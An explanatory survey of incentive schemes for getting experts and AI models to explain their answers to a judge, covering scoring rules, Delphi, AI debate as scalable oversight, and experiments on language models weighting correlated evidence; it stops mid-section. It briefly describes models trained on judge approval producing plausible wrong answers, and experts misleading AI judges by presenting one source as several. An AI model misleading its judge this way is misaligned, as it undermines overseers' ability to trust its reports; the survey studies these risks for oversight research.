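# Asking AI systems to explain their answers to a judge: incentives, debate and the oversight of systems that know more than we do

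## Answers, explanations and judges: the problem and its terms

People often have to rely on someone who knows more than they do, as a patient relies on a doctor or a court on an expert witness. Users now rely on AI systems in the same way every day, and increasingly so do the companies that train them. One response is to ask the speaker for reasons along with the answer, and to reward the speaker for those reasons. Economists have studied such rewards for people, as part of the theory of eliciting information. AI safety researchers have studied them for AI models, mostly in the form of debate, where two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. In both cases, the speaker knows more than the listener and may gain by misleading them, so the rewards have to make honest explanation the speaker's best policy.

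### A physicist with a chemistry question

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, Bowman (2023) described exam questions that his colleagues had written to create such a gap in knowledge. One gives the ingredients of a reaction, mentions that a bright yellow compound forms, and asks how many chemically distinct isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement) make up the final product. Someone with doctoral training in the right branch of chemistry can answer it, but a physicist usually can't, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got only 39% of such questions right with a search tool. The strongest models now get most of them right, so the chemist in what follows could just as well be an AI system.

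Suppose the question has four options, and the physicist must say how likely each one is. The chemist says only "C". The physicist must decide whether to trust the chemist without knowing whether the chemist worked out the answer, guessed, or lied because the chemist profits if the physicist picks C.

A track record helps. If the chemist got 80 of the last 100 such questions right, then 80% is a sensible degree of belief in C, and for many purposes that is enough. But somebody had to know the answers to those questions to compile the record. The 80% is also an average over easy and hard questions, and the physicist can't tell which kind this one is. Worse, a record from questions with known answers may not carry over to questions that nobody can check, which are the ones where a dishonest expert is least likely to be caught.

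Suppose the chemist now explains which compound is the yellow one, what it reacts with next, where the new group can attach, and how many arrangements that leaves. The physicist could not have produced this argument but can test parts of it by recounting the arrangements or looking up the colour. Bowman remarks that the literature does contain this sort of fact, though many papers on the compounds leave the colour out. Reasons also help when a second chemist says "C", because they let the physicist see whether the two chemists worked separately or both relied on the same paper.

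An expert who chooses which reasons to give can sway a judge without saying anything false. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a thesis on reasoning with limited information, retells an example from the economics of persuasion. A court must convict or acquit 100 defendants. The judge knows that 30 are guilty but not which 30. The prosecutor knows which, and wants as many convictions as possible. Identifying all the guilty defendants to the judge would bring 30 convictions. Instead, the prosecutor groups the 30 guilty defendants with 29 innocent ones chosen at random, and truthfully tells the judge that 30 of these 59 are guilty. Each of the 59 is now more likely guilty than not, so a judge who wants to be right as often as possible convicts them all. The judge gets 71 of the 100 cases right, one more than by acquitting everybody without hearing from the prosecutor.

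The *expert* is the person or AI system that knows more and gives the answer, here the chemist. The *judge* hears the expert and then states a belief or gives a verdict. The *principal* wants the answer and sets the rewards, and may be the physicist or a company that hires both the chemist and the physicist. The *explanation* is the reasons or evidence that the expert gives. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which an event, a test or a reference solution may reveal, or which may never be known. The division of roles follows *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025), which uses "supervisor" for the judge and "rationale" for the explanation.

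In *scalable oversight*, the expert is an AI system and the judge supervises it on tasks that the judge cannot fully check unaided. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the aim as helping a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model. Bowman finds the term somewhat vague and sets a narrower goal. He would accept a method that leaves many questions open, as long as people can trust its answers to the rest. He argues that if a model proposes molecules to try against a new disease and nobody can tell why it chose them, the proposal is close to useless.

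### Paying for a probability

The older part of the theory deals with answers alone. Neyman's example is a meteorologist forecasting the chance of rain. An obvious scheme pays in proportion to the probability the meteorologist gave to what happened, so a forecast of 80% earns 80 cents if it rains and 20 cents if it stays dry. A meteorologist who believes the chance of rain is 80% expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 cents from saying so, but 80 cents from saying 100%. Under this scheme, anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not does best to claim certainty.

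A *scoring rule* is a formula that pays for a stated probability once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition: a rule is *proper* if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. It pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For someone who believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is

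$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this expression in *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero exactly where *q* = *p*. For a meteorologist who believes the probability is 80%, three possible reports compare as follows.

| Report | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.592 |
| 80% | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.500 |
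| 95% | −0.051 | −2.996 | −0.640 |

The honest report has the highest expected score. The 95% report is closer to the real belief than the 60% report but does worse, because the logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. It doesn't matter much that the scores are negative, because the principal can add a fixed amount to every score, or multiply every score by a positive number, without changing which report does best.

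Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, reverse the sign so that scores are penalties, as most recent statisticians do. They trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score for weather forecasts that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. Under Brier's rule, which is also strictly proper, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0.

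This assumes that the forecaster cares about their average score. Someone who only wants to top a leaderboard after a few questions may do better by gambling. Scoring rules also work on judges, provided they too care about their average. In an experiment with human debaters, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) scored judges by a strictly proper rule and asked them to maximise their average score over many debates. They also deducted 0.05 points for every turn, so that judges would end a debate when they expected too little new information from another turn to justify the deduction.

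None of these rules rewards forecasters for giving their reasons. A meteorologist who says 80% after studying the pressure charts gets the same score as one who says 80% on a hunch, and writing out the reasons takes time. When Srinivasan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, they knew of no mechanism that gave people an incentive to explain their beliefs. They proposed one and proved that honest explanation is an equilibrium under it.

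An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by departing alone. It need not be a good outcome. Suppose an expert never writes explanations and a judge never reads them. The expert gains nothing by starting to write, because the judge won't read the explanations, and the judge gains nothing by starting to look, because there is nothing to read. Silence is therefore an equilibrium. Honest explanation can be another, if the judge insists on reasons and the reward makes up for the effort of giving them. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium shows that honesty is stable once everyone expects it, but not that people or models will ever reach that point.

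### When the expert is a model

Developers train a language model with a numerical reward, which plays the part that payment plays for people. In the simplest version, the model produces several answers to a question and a judge marks the better one. Human time is expensive, so developers usually train a second model to predict the judge's marks and use this *reward model* to score the many answers that no person will read. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, planned to train a model in the same way to predict judges' verdicts on debates. An algorithm then adjusts the first model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, and the cycle repeats. If the rewards come from another AI model acting as judge, the method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

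The reward can also depend on the judge's stated confidence. In the debates Bowman described, a judge who ends up 75% sure of answer A gives a small positive reward to the model that argued for A and a small negative one to its opponent.

In every version the reward depends on what the judge approves, and the judge may be wrong. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of deciding whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice. A correct answer may need detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and the person marking the answers may have neither. A model that learns from such marks, they write, might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate best. It can then produce plausible wrong answers without any intention to deceive, because training favoured whatever the judge approved.

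Training a model is only partly like paying a person. A person can read a contract and work out how to earn the most under it, whereas training changes a model's behaviour through many small adjustments. These may stall well short of the behaviour that would earn the highest reward, or reach it and then drift away. Irving and colleagues therefore separated the hope that telling the truth is the winning strategy from the hope that training can find that strategy and keep to it. An economist's proof about incentives is relevant only to the first hope.

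### Delphi, tournaments and debate

The practice of systematically asking experts for their reasons goes back at least to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the Air Force. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe an experiment from about a decade earlier. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart, and after the first one an interviewer asked each expert to explain the reasoning behind their estimate. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, reports that the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times at the end.

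Brown explains the usual procedure with a question about the world's population in the year 2000:

1. Each expert gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question.
2. The organisers send back the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. The experts may revise, and they give their reasons, such as better birth control for a low figure or medical advances for a high one.
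3. The experts read a summary of the reasons on each side and criticise the ones that fail to convince them.
4. They read the counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The median of these is the group's answer.

In Delphi, the experts never meet, because the designers wanted to keep dominant personalities and majority pressure from influencing them. They presented the method as a replacement for face-to-face debate.

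It is less clear whether the Delphi method made anyone more accurate. Nobody could look up the right number of bombs, so the narrowing from 100 to three shows only agreement. In 1964 RAND staff answered almanac questions whose answers were on record. The group that received feedback from its other members converged more tightly than a control group that received none, but was no more accurate. In Robert Campbell's study of business forecasting students, Delphi groups predicted 16 economic series more accurately than groups that used the traditional methods. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a later RAND critique, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. A bigger gap for this report is that none of these trials isolates the effect of the reasons. Experts in a full Delphi exercise received reasons and statistics together with a chance to revise their answers,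 and nothing they earned depended on how good their reasons were.

Forecasting tournaments reward accurate probabilities but mostly don't reward the reasoning behind them. Good Judgment Open scores its participants by Brier's rule and Metaculus, another public forecasting site, by the logarithmic rule, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. Participants can post comments, but their scores depend on their probabilities. A tournament also needs dozens of questions to tell skill from luck, so a competitor with a spare hour does better to correct a rough guess than to build a careful model of a single question. Some forecasters complain that this wastes their reasoning, the most valuable thing they produce. A reader who learns that the crowd gives an event a 7% chance learns little about which facts drive the figure and can't tell what news should change it.

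The second line of work starts from the supervision of machines. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, sorted tasks by how much a person can help. People can perform some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image. They can't perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In a third group of tasks, a person can look at the answer, and even at an explanation of it, and still miss a subtle flaw. For this group, they proposed having a second model point out the flaws. They illustrated the idea with the board game Go. If AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, recommends a move, a novice can't assess it. But the novice can watch two copies of the program play on from that move to the end of the game, and count the score.

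Srinivasan and colleagues, who had a grant from OpenAI for research on supervising advanced AI, have since connected the two lines of work by citing both Delphi and debate as related to their own payment scheme. A meteorologist's reward depends on the weather, a debater's on a verdict, and a Delphi panellist's on neither. So the question for each scheme is what the speaker's reward depends on, and whether an honest explanation earns the most.

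## Deciding whether an explanation is worth asking for

Before asking for explanations, a principal needs to know what they would add to the answers alone. In standard models of how groups pool information, they add nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that these models usually assume the experts' evidence is independent, in which case a listener can learn everything useful that an expert knows from the probability the expert states.

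Their own argument for explanations is that they help a judge avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a judge thinks a new drug is as likely to work as to fail, and two experts each say there is an 80% chance that it works. If both experts read the same trial report, the second opinion adds nothing and the judge should say 80%. If each ran a separate trial, the judge should say about 94%, because each trial multiplies the odds by four, taking them from 1:1 to 4:1 and then to 16:1. The experts give the same two numbers in both cases, so the judge needs their reasons to know which case holds.

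The right answer can even be above 94%. Suppose both experts read the same discouraging report, which on its own would cut the odds to 1:4, and each also ran a trial that multiplies the odds by 16. Each expert again says 80%. But the judge should count the report once and both trials, which gives odds of 64:1, or more than 98%.

### How much explanations add when evidence overlaps

In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, each expert's evidence consists of independent pieces, some private and some shared with other experts. The experts speak in turn, and each hears everything said before. Giving only a probability reveals the total of an expert's pieces, while adding an explanation reveals the individual pieces, so listeners can skip any they have already counted.

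The calculation is easier in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add instead of multiplying. The strength τ is the average amount by which one expert's evidence moves the log odds towards the truth. In the model, this amount varies between experts with a normal distribution of variance 2τ, so some experts' evidence moves the log odds away from the truth. The overlap ρ is the fraction of an expert's evidence that any one other expert also holds. The parameter α sets how quickly the new information from additional experts runs out.

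Take a judge who hears *t* experts without explanations. The judge knows ρ, so they know how much the experts' evidence overlaps on average, but not which part of it overlaps on this question. The best the judge can do is to discount everybody equally, and the expected shift towards the truth is then

$$\frac{t\tau}{1+(t-1)\rho}.$$

However many experts the judge consults, this never exceeds τ/ρ.

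With explanations, the judge adds up only what is new. The first expert contributes τ, the second (1 − ρ)τ, and each later expert (1 − ρ)^α times as much as the one before. The total is τ*F*, where

$$F = 1+(1-\rho)\,\frac{1-(1-\rho)^{\alpha(t-1)}}{1-(1-\rho)^{\alpha}}.$$

If α is 1, additional experts soon add little new information. If α is close to 0, the experts all share one body of evidence but each also has some that the others lack, so each additional expert adds almost as much as the second did.

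For τ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, three experts without explanations move the log odds by 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5. With explanations and α = 1, they contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. With α = 0.5, the third expert contributes about 0.35 instead of 0.25.

| Number of experts | No explanations | Explanations, α = 1 | Explanations, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
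| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| No limit | 2 | 2 | 2.71 |

These gains are modest. Starting from even odds, a judge who picks the likelier answer would be right about 76% of the time after hearing one such expert, 81% after three who give only numbers, and 83% after three who explain. Whether the extra two percentage points justify asking for explanations depends on the stakes and on how much effort or money it would take to consult more experts instead. With α = 1, seven experts who give only numbers help the judge exactly as much as three who explain. With α = 0.5, it takes thirteen who give only numbers to match three who explain, and ten who explain help more than any number who don't.

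A larger expected shift isn't necessarily better, because the judge's final belief also varies more from one question to the next. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore proved separately that the judge's expected logarithmic score also rises whenever ρ is strictly between 0 and 1.

Explanations add nothing when ρ is 0 or 1. If ρ is 0, the experts' evidence doesn't overlap, and the judge can add up their log odds. If ρ is 1, the experts all have the same evidence, so the judge needs to listen to only one of them. Between those values, the judge knows that some of the evidence is shared but can't work out the shared part from their log odds alone. All this assumes the judge knows ρ. A judge who doesn't know whether the two drug experts read the same report needs their reasons even if ρ is actually 0 or 1, so the formulas probably understate the value of explanations in practice.

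### Where the assumptions fail

The top row of the table shows that an explanation is worth nothing when there is only one expert, because the model assumes that every expert reasons perfectly and so the judge has no mistakes to catch. This result would surprise the physicist who wants to check a chemist's reasoning before believing the answer. The model is narrow because it measures the value of explanations for sorting out overlap but not for finding errors.

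The experts in the model also share a common prior, meaning that they held the same belief before they saw any evidence. Real experts often don't. One of the two drug experts might have started at 50% and moved to 80% because of a trial. The other might have started at 80%, because most drugs of this type work, and learned nothing since. A judge who assumes that both started at 50% will treat the second expert's prior as if it were evidence from a trial. The judge would notice this mistake if the experts gave their reasons, so explanations are more useful when experts don't share a prior.

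Dropping the assumption that explanations are complete has the opposite effect. In the model, an explanation reveals exactly what the expert's evidence is worth. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports experiments in which people who passed on information in their own words tended to leave out how reliable it was. They left it out because it didn't come to mind, not because they thought it was unimportant or hard to convey. As a result, reliable and unreliable information had similar effects on listeners. A judge in that position might correctly see that two experts rely on the same trial and still not know whether it had 20 patients or 2,000.

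The judge must also calculate probabilities correctly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests whether language models can do this when they have all the facts they need. Each model saw six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also stated the correlation between reports from the same source, meaning how strongly they tended to be right or wrong together, so each of the 2,976 cases had an exact correct probability. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if the correlation is 0, as 1.70 if it is 0.3, as 1.27 if it is 0.6 and as one if it is complete. An older formula by Clemen and Winkler for correlated normal errors gives similar values and has the same form as the discount in the model above.

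Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model run without reasoning, gave three completely correlated reports a weight of 2.9, so it counted one piece of evidence nearly three times. GPT-6 Luna, also run without reasoning, made the opposite error and stayed too close to the prior. Shao and colleagues then tried a common remedy, telling the models to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases and became less accurate, because they threw away good evidence. For Haiku, the instruction helped when the reports were completely correlated and hurt when they were uncorrelated. It is therefore better to find out what the sources share than to apply a blanket rule against double counting.

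Outside an experiment, nobody tells the judge the correlation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this harder situation by giving AI judges either one news report of a claim or three copies of that report from three outlets. With three copies, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Meta's small model Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for Microsoft's phi4, but only from 64% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from 2025. When a note said that the copies had a single source, Gemini rejected every claim, although it had often accepted claims from a single source without the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about how to count the copies.

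Labels alone can greatly change how much weight a model gives to evidence. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the evidence the same and changed only how they divided it into sources. Presenting one source as several added 10 to 33 percentage points to its effect on the models' decisions, and merging separate sources into one removed 9 to 32 points. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes the weight of evidence even if nothing in the conversation confirms the claim. An expert who wants to mislead such a judge can present one trial as three, so explanations help against double counting only if the expert has a reason to describe the sources honestly.

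### What happens when people share reasons

The best-known experiment on people took place at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015 (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017, *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*). The 5,180 people in the audience first worked alone to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then split into groups of five, and each group tried to agree on answers to four of the eight questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

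The main analysis used the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answer sheets. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates. A second chance to think doesn't explain this, because the second round of individual answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on the four questions the groups had not discussed.

Discussion also created overlap within groups, as their members' answers moved closer together, while the groups moved further apart. Averaging the revised answers of people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging those of the same number of people from fewer groups. This fits the overlap model well, because once five people have talked, a second answer from their group adds little compared with an answer from another group.

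It is less certain that exchanging reasons made the groups more accurate. They exchanged numbers, confidence and arguments together, and there was no group that exchanged only numbers for comparison. Navajas and colleagues offer two pieces of indirect evidence. They simulated seven simple ways of combining the five initial estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the real groups beat all seven. They also repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 20 groups of five and asked participants how they had reached agreement. Participants gave sharing arguments and reasoning together an average rating of 7.7 out of 10, while averaging their estimates got 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the question. However, people are not always good at saying how they reached a decision. Estimating the height of a tower also leaves room for quick, useful arguments that other questions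 may not.

Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, isolated the reasons much better. They gave participants 15 financial problems with an accepted right answer, on topics such as compound interest or the relation between interest rates and bond prices. Each speaker chose an answer and recorded an explanation, and was more likely to earn a bonus if a listener then answered correctly. A separate group of listeners answered each problem, then learned one speaker's choice and, on a random selection of the problems, also heard the explanation. They could then change their answer.

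When listeners learned only the speaker's choice, the share of correct answers rose from 55.4% to 59.5%. When they also heard the explanation, it rose from 55.2% to 62.7%, almost twice the gain. Each listener heard only one speaker, and in the overlap model, explanations have no value in that case. The extra gain must come from something the model omits, most likely listeners' ability to recognise a good argument.

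Listeners are much worse at recognising a bad explanation than a good one. The whole gain from hearing explanations came from listeners who started out wrong and met a speaker who was right. They adopted the right answer 42.8% of the time if they saw only the speaker's choice and 55.8% of the time if they heard the reasons. Explanations made almost no difference to listeners who started out right and met a speaker who was wrong. They gave up their correct answer 23.1% of the time without an explanation and 22.9% of the time with one.

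One problem was whether actively managed funds earn investors more than passive ones after costs. The usual argument for the wrong answer was that active managers can react quickly to the market. This argument appeared in 57.2% of the explanations for the wrong answer and 2.9% of those for the right one, and it made listeners more likely to copy the wrong answer, by over 20 percentage points. Its premise is true but incomplete, so the argument is hard to reject for anyone who doesn't know about the fees.

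Graeber and colleagues classified the arguments to find the cause of the asymmetry. Sound arguments appeared in 55.8% of explanations when listeners could learn from a correct speaker, but in 4.7% when a wrong speaker could mislead them, and 51.0% of the explanations in the second group contained a fallacious argument. This difference accounted for at most a quarter of the asymmetry. Richness, meaning how detailed, well organised and specific an explanation was, accounted for about 60%. Telling listeners how confident the speaker was had no significant effect, so explanations did more than convey confidence. Hearing an explanation raised the rate of learning from correct speakers by 13 points and reading a transcript raised it by 8.1, so most of the effect did not depend on hearing the speaker's voice.

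This is only partly good news for a principal. Listeners followed rich explanations, and in this experiment rich explanations usually came from people who were right. But the speakers gained by helping their listeners, and Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between richness and truth may weaken or reverse if speakers want to persuade, as with elaborate conspiracy theories. The size of the average benefit is also open to interpretation. Graeber and colleagues describe it as a strong improvement in the 2024 version of their paper, but in a later version (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2026) they say that explanations improve average accuracy "somewhat".

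### What happens when language models share reasons

A principal who consults AI systems can easily get many answers, so the fair comparison for an explanation is with a good average of several models' numbers, which is hard to beat. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, errors fell sharply as the number of independent forecasts in the average rose from one to five, and fell a little more up to 15. Variations on simple averaging made no meaningful difference. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether weaker models combined can beat a stronger one without exchanging any reasons. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons, each with more than 1,000 questions, and used past questions to set each model's weight. In 11 of the 16, some pair of weaker models did at least as well as the strongest model. Adding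 more models did not consistently help.

Overlap is a likely reason for that. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that the strongest general-purpose models make closely correlated forecasts, and that a second forecast from the same model adds only a fraction of what one from a different but similarly skilled model would. With a budget of five forecasts per question, the best plan spread them over four models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of a group of models with correlated mistakes, which holds however many models are added. This bound is the counterpart of the limit τ/ρ. The overlap between AI experts is large but not complete, which puts them in the range where explanations have some value in the model of Srinivasan and colleagues.

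Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether models can realise that value. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models forecast in groups of three, made up of either one copy of each model or three copies of the same model. The forecasters in a group first answered each question independently. Each then read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, criticised the reasoning and gave a new forecast. The median was the group's answer. The study also varied whether the forecasters in a group received the same background information or different parts of it. The table gives the groups' log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

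| Group | Background information | Before sharing reasons | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different parts | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different parts | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Different models improved by about 4% and copies of one model did not improve, as one would expect if ρ is near 1 for copies and lower for different models. But the evidence is thin, because only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for having run four tests. The background information did not improve the forecasts even before any sharing, so the experiment couldn't show whether models use explanations to pool separate facts, which is the mechanism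 in the overlap model.

The design also has the same gap as in Buenos Aires. Every forecaster saw the others' numbers and reasons together, so part of the improvement may come from the numbers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyses 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from human tournaments, and finds that people who regularly wrote reasons were modestly more accurate than the average forecaster on the same questions. This doesn't settle the matter either, because better forecasters may simply be more willing to write. A principal who has some questions with known answers can test whether the reasons help by giving the judge the same experts' probabilities twice, once with their reasons and once without, and scoring both verdicts.

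## Paying for explanations when the outcome will be known

The answers to some questions eventually become known, such as whether it will rain or what a drug trial will find. For these, a principal can wait for the outcome and then pay by a scoring rule. Srinivasan and colleagues designed their "deliberation mechanism" for such questions. The principal scores the judge's probability and pays each expert for improving it.

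### Paying for the judge's improvement

The mechanism handles a yes-or-no question in four steps:

1. Experts arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier reports and every probability the judge has stated so far.
2. The expert combines this record with their own evidence and reports a probability, honestly or not. They may add an explanation, which costs them effort.
3. The judge reads the report and states a new probability to the principal.
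4. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays everyone. The judge earns the logarithmic score of each probability they stated, minus the score of the starting probability. Each expert earns the change in the judge's score between the moment before their report and the moment after it, multiplied by a scale that the principal chose.

Economists call a payment for the difference between successive scores a *market scoring rule*. Suppose the judge gives a drug a 60% chance of working, and an expert's report moves them to 80%. If the drug works, the judge's score rises from ln 0.6 to ln 0.8, a gain of 0.29. If it fails, the score falls from ln 0.4 to ln 0.2, a loss of 0.69. An expert who believes the chance is 80% expects to earn about 0.09, while one who believes it is 60% but still moves the judge to 80% expects to lose about 0.10.

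An expert can't change the score the judge had before the expert arrived, so the expert does best if the judge ends up sharing the expert's belief. Unlike the prosecutor in the earlier example, who wanted convictions whatever the truth, an expert paid under this rule has no stake in either answer. That holds only if the expert cares about nothing but the payment. An employee of the drug's manufacturer might gladly lose 0.10 to raise the judge's opinion of the drug.

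The name comes from prediction markets, where the same payment takes the form of a trade. The expert buys shares from an automated dealer, and each share pays 1 if the drug works. The dealer's price rises from 0.60 to 0.80 as the expert buys. Raising the price that far takes 0.98 shares, which cost 0.69 in total, so the expert makes 0.29 if the drug works and loses 0.69 if it fails. In one version of the deliberation mechanism, the judge makes these trades on the experts' behalf, but only for experts who explain themselves.

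*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result on how much such a rule can cost the principal. If every expert has the same scale, the differences between successive scores cancel, leaving only the last score minus the first. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the total payment to experts can't exceed 0.69 times the scale, however many report.

### Covering the cost of explaining

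If writing the explanation takes effort worth 1 to the expert, they won't do it for an expected payment of 0.09. The principal has to multiply the payment by about eleven.

That figure is for one move, from 60% to 80%. The principal sets the scale without knowing how far an expert will move the judge, so the condition in the paper averages over all the moves an expert might make. The scale must be greater than the cost of explaining divided by the average improvement. This average has no simple formula, but it can be computed numerically, and the table gives it for one of the cases in the previous section, where the judge starts at even odds and any two experts share half their evidence (τ = 1, ρ = 0.5, α = 1).

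| Expert | Average improvement in the judge's log score | Scale needed if explaining costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.201 | 5.0 |
| Second | 0.074 | 13.5 |
| Third | 0.032 | 31 |

Later experts have less to add, so they need a larger scale. But when the scale rises from one expert to the next, the differences no longer cancel and the principal's costs are no longer capped. Suppose the first expert wrongly moves the judge from 50% to 10%, the second moves the judge back to 50%, and the drug then works. With the scales in the table, the first expert owes 8.0 and the second earns 21.7, so the principal pays a net 13.7 even though the judge is back at 50%.

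Averaging creates another difficulty because experts in the mechanism decide whether to explain after seeing their evidence, when some already know that it will barely move the judge. An expert whose evidence justifies moving from 60% to 62% expects an improvement of 0.0008, which is too small for any scale in the table to turn into a payment of 1. An expert who studies the question thoroughly and confirms the 60% expects no improvement. Often that is fine, because the principal has little to learn from these experts. But an expert may have found one good trial in the drug's favour and an equally good one against it, and later experts would need to know about both to avoid counting either twice.

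### Why a trusted expert won't explain

Even a large payment scale doesn't get an explanation from an expert whom the judge trusts. The expert has seen everything the judge has seen, plus their own evidence, so if the expert is honest and reasons correctly, the judge adopts the expert's number. An explanation wouldn't change the judge's opinion any further, so the expert would earn nothing extra for giving one. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if explaining takes any effort at all, the expert does strictly better by giving only the number. This fits the complaint that published forecasts reveal little of their reasoning. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends that complaint to forecasters hired by Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

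The explanation would still help later experts and the judge avoid double counting, but the expert who writes it doesn't share in that benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues propose that the judge announce in advance that they will ignore any report without an explanation. Such a report then leaves the judge's stated probability unchanged, so the expert who made it earns zero. If payments are scaled up enough, an expert who explains expects to earn enough to outweigh the effort. The paper's central theorem is that, given this commitment, it is an equilibrium for every expert to explain and for everyone to report honestly.

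The judge might not keep this commitment. Suppose the principal pays the judge by a logarithmic score, and the judge believes 60% until a trusted expert reports 80% without explanation. The judge now believes 80% too. Sticking to 60% would lower the judge's expected score by 0.09, which is exactly what the expert would have earned before scaling. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the judge always does best by stating their true belief, so an unexplained but informative report gives the judge a reason to break the commitment. The paper assumes that the judge can bind themselves and doesn't explain how. If experts expect the judge to give in, they will go back to reporting numbers without explanations.

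A judge who handles many questions has some reason to keep ignoring unexplained reports. With three experts and the values in the table, explanations raise the judge's total expected score by about 0.055 per question, so the judge recovers the score lost by ignoring one unexplained report of 80% within two questions, if doing so keeps later experts explaining. A principal could also use software that deletes unexplained reports before the judge sees them. The information in those reports can still reach the judge, because in the mechanism later experts still see the silent expert's number. The next expert who explains can include it in their own report and collect the payment for both.

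The commitment is harder to defend when an expert knows something but can't put it into words. A radiologist may be right about a scan far more often than they can say why. Hossain and colleagues wanted such people to be able to take part, so their evidence market accepts a probability, evidence or both. The market multiplies log scores by a scale that starts high and falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader earns the new scale times the new log score, minus the old scale times the old log score. Log scores are negative, so a trader whose evidence lowers the scale gains even if the probability stays the same. If the market is at 60% and someone's evidence lowers the scale from 10 to 9 without changing the probability, they earn 0.51 if the drug works and 0.92 if it fails. The deliberation mechanism would pay them nothing for confirming the 60%. The evidence market also caps the principal's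 costs.

This removes the need for a threat, but Hossain and colleagues assume that providing evidence takes no effort. A trader won't write up their evidence for an expected 0.67 if the effort is worth 1 to them. Somebody also has to rate the evidence. For questions whose outcome will be known, Hossain and colleagues propose an AI judge and measure quality by how far the evidence moves the judge's probability in either direction. A good judge would ignore worthless evidence, but a trader could profit by misleading a gullible one. Even with a good judge, a trader with two pieces of evidence that cancel out earns more by submitting them one at a time, because each moves the judge's probability and the two together would not.

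### Reasons that only fit the answer

The equilibrium in the deliberation mechanism is strict for beliefs, meaning that an expert who misstates their probability expects to earn less. It is only weak for explanations, because an expert can give any reasons that support the stated probability and earn the same.

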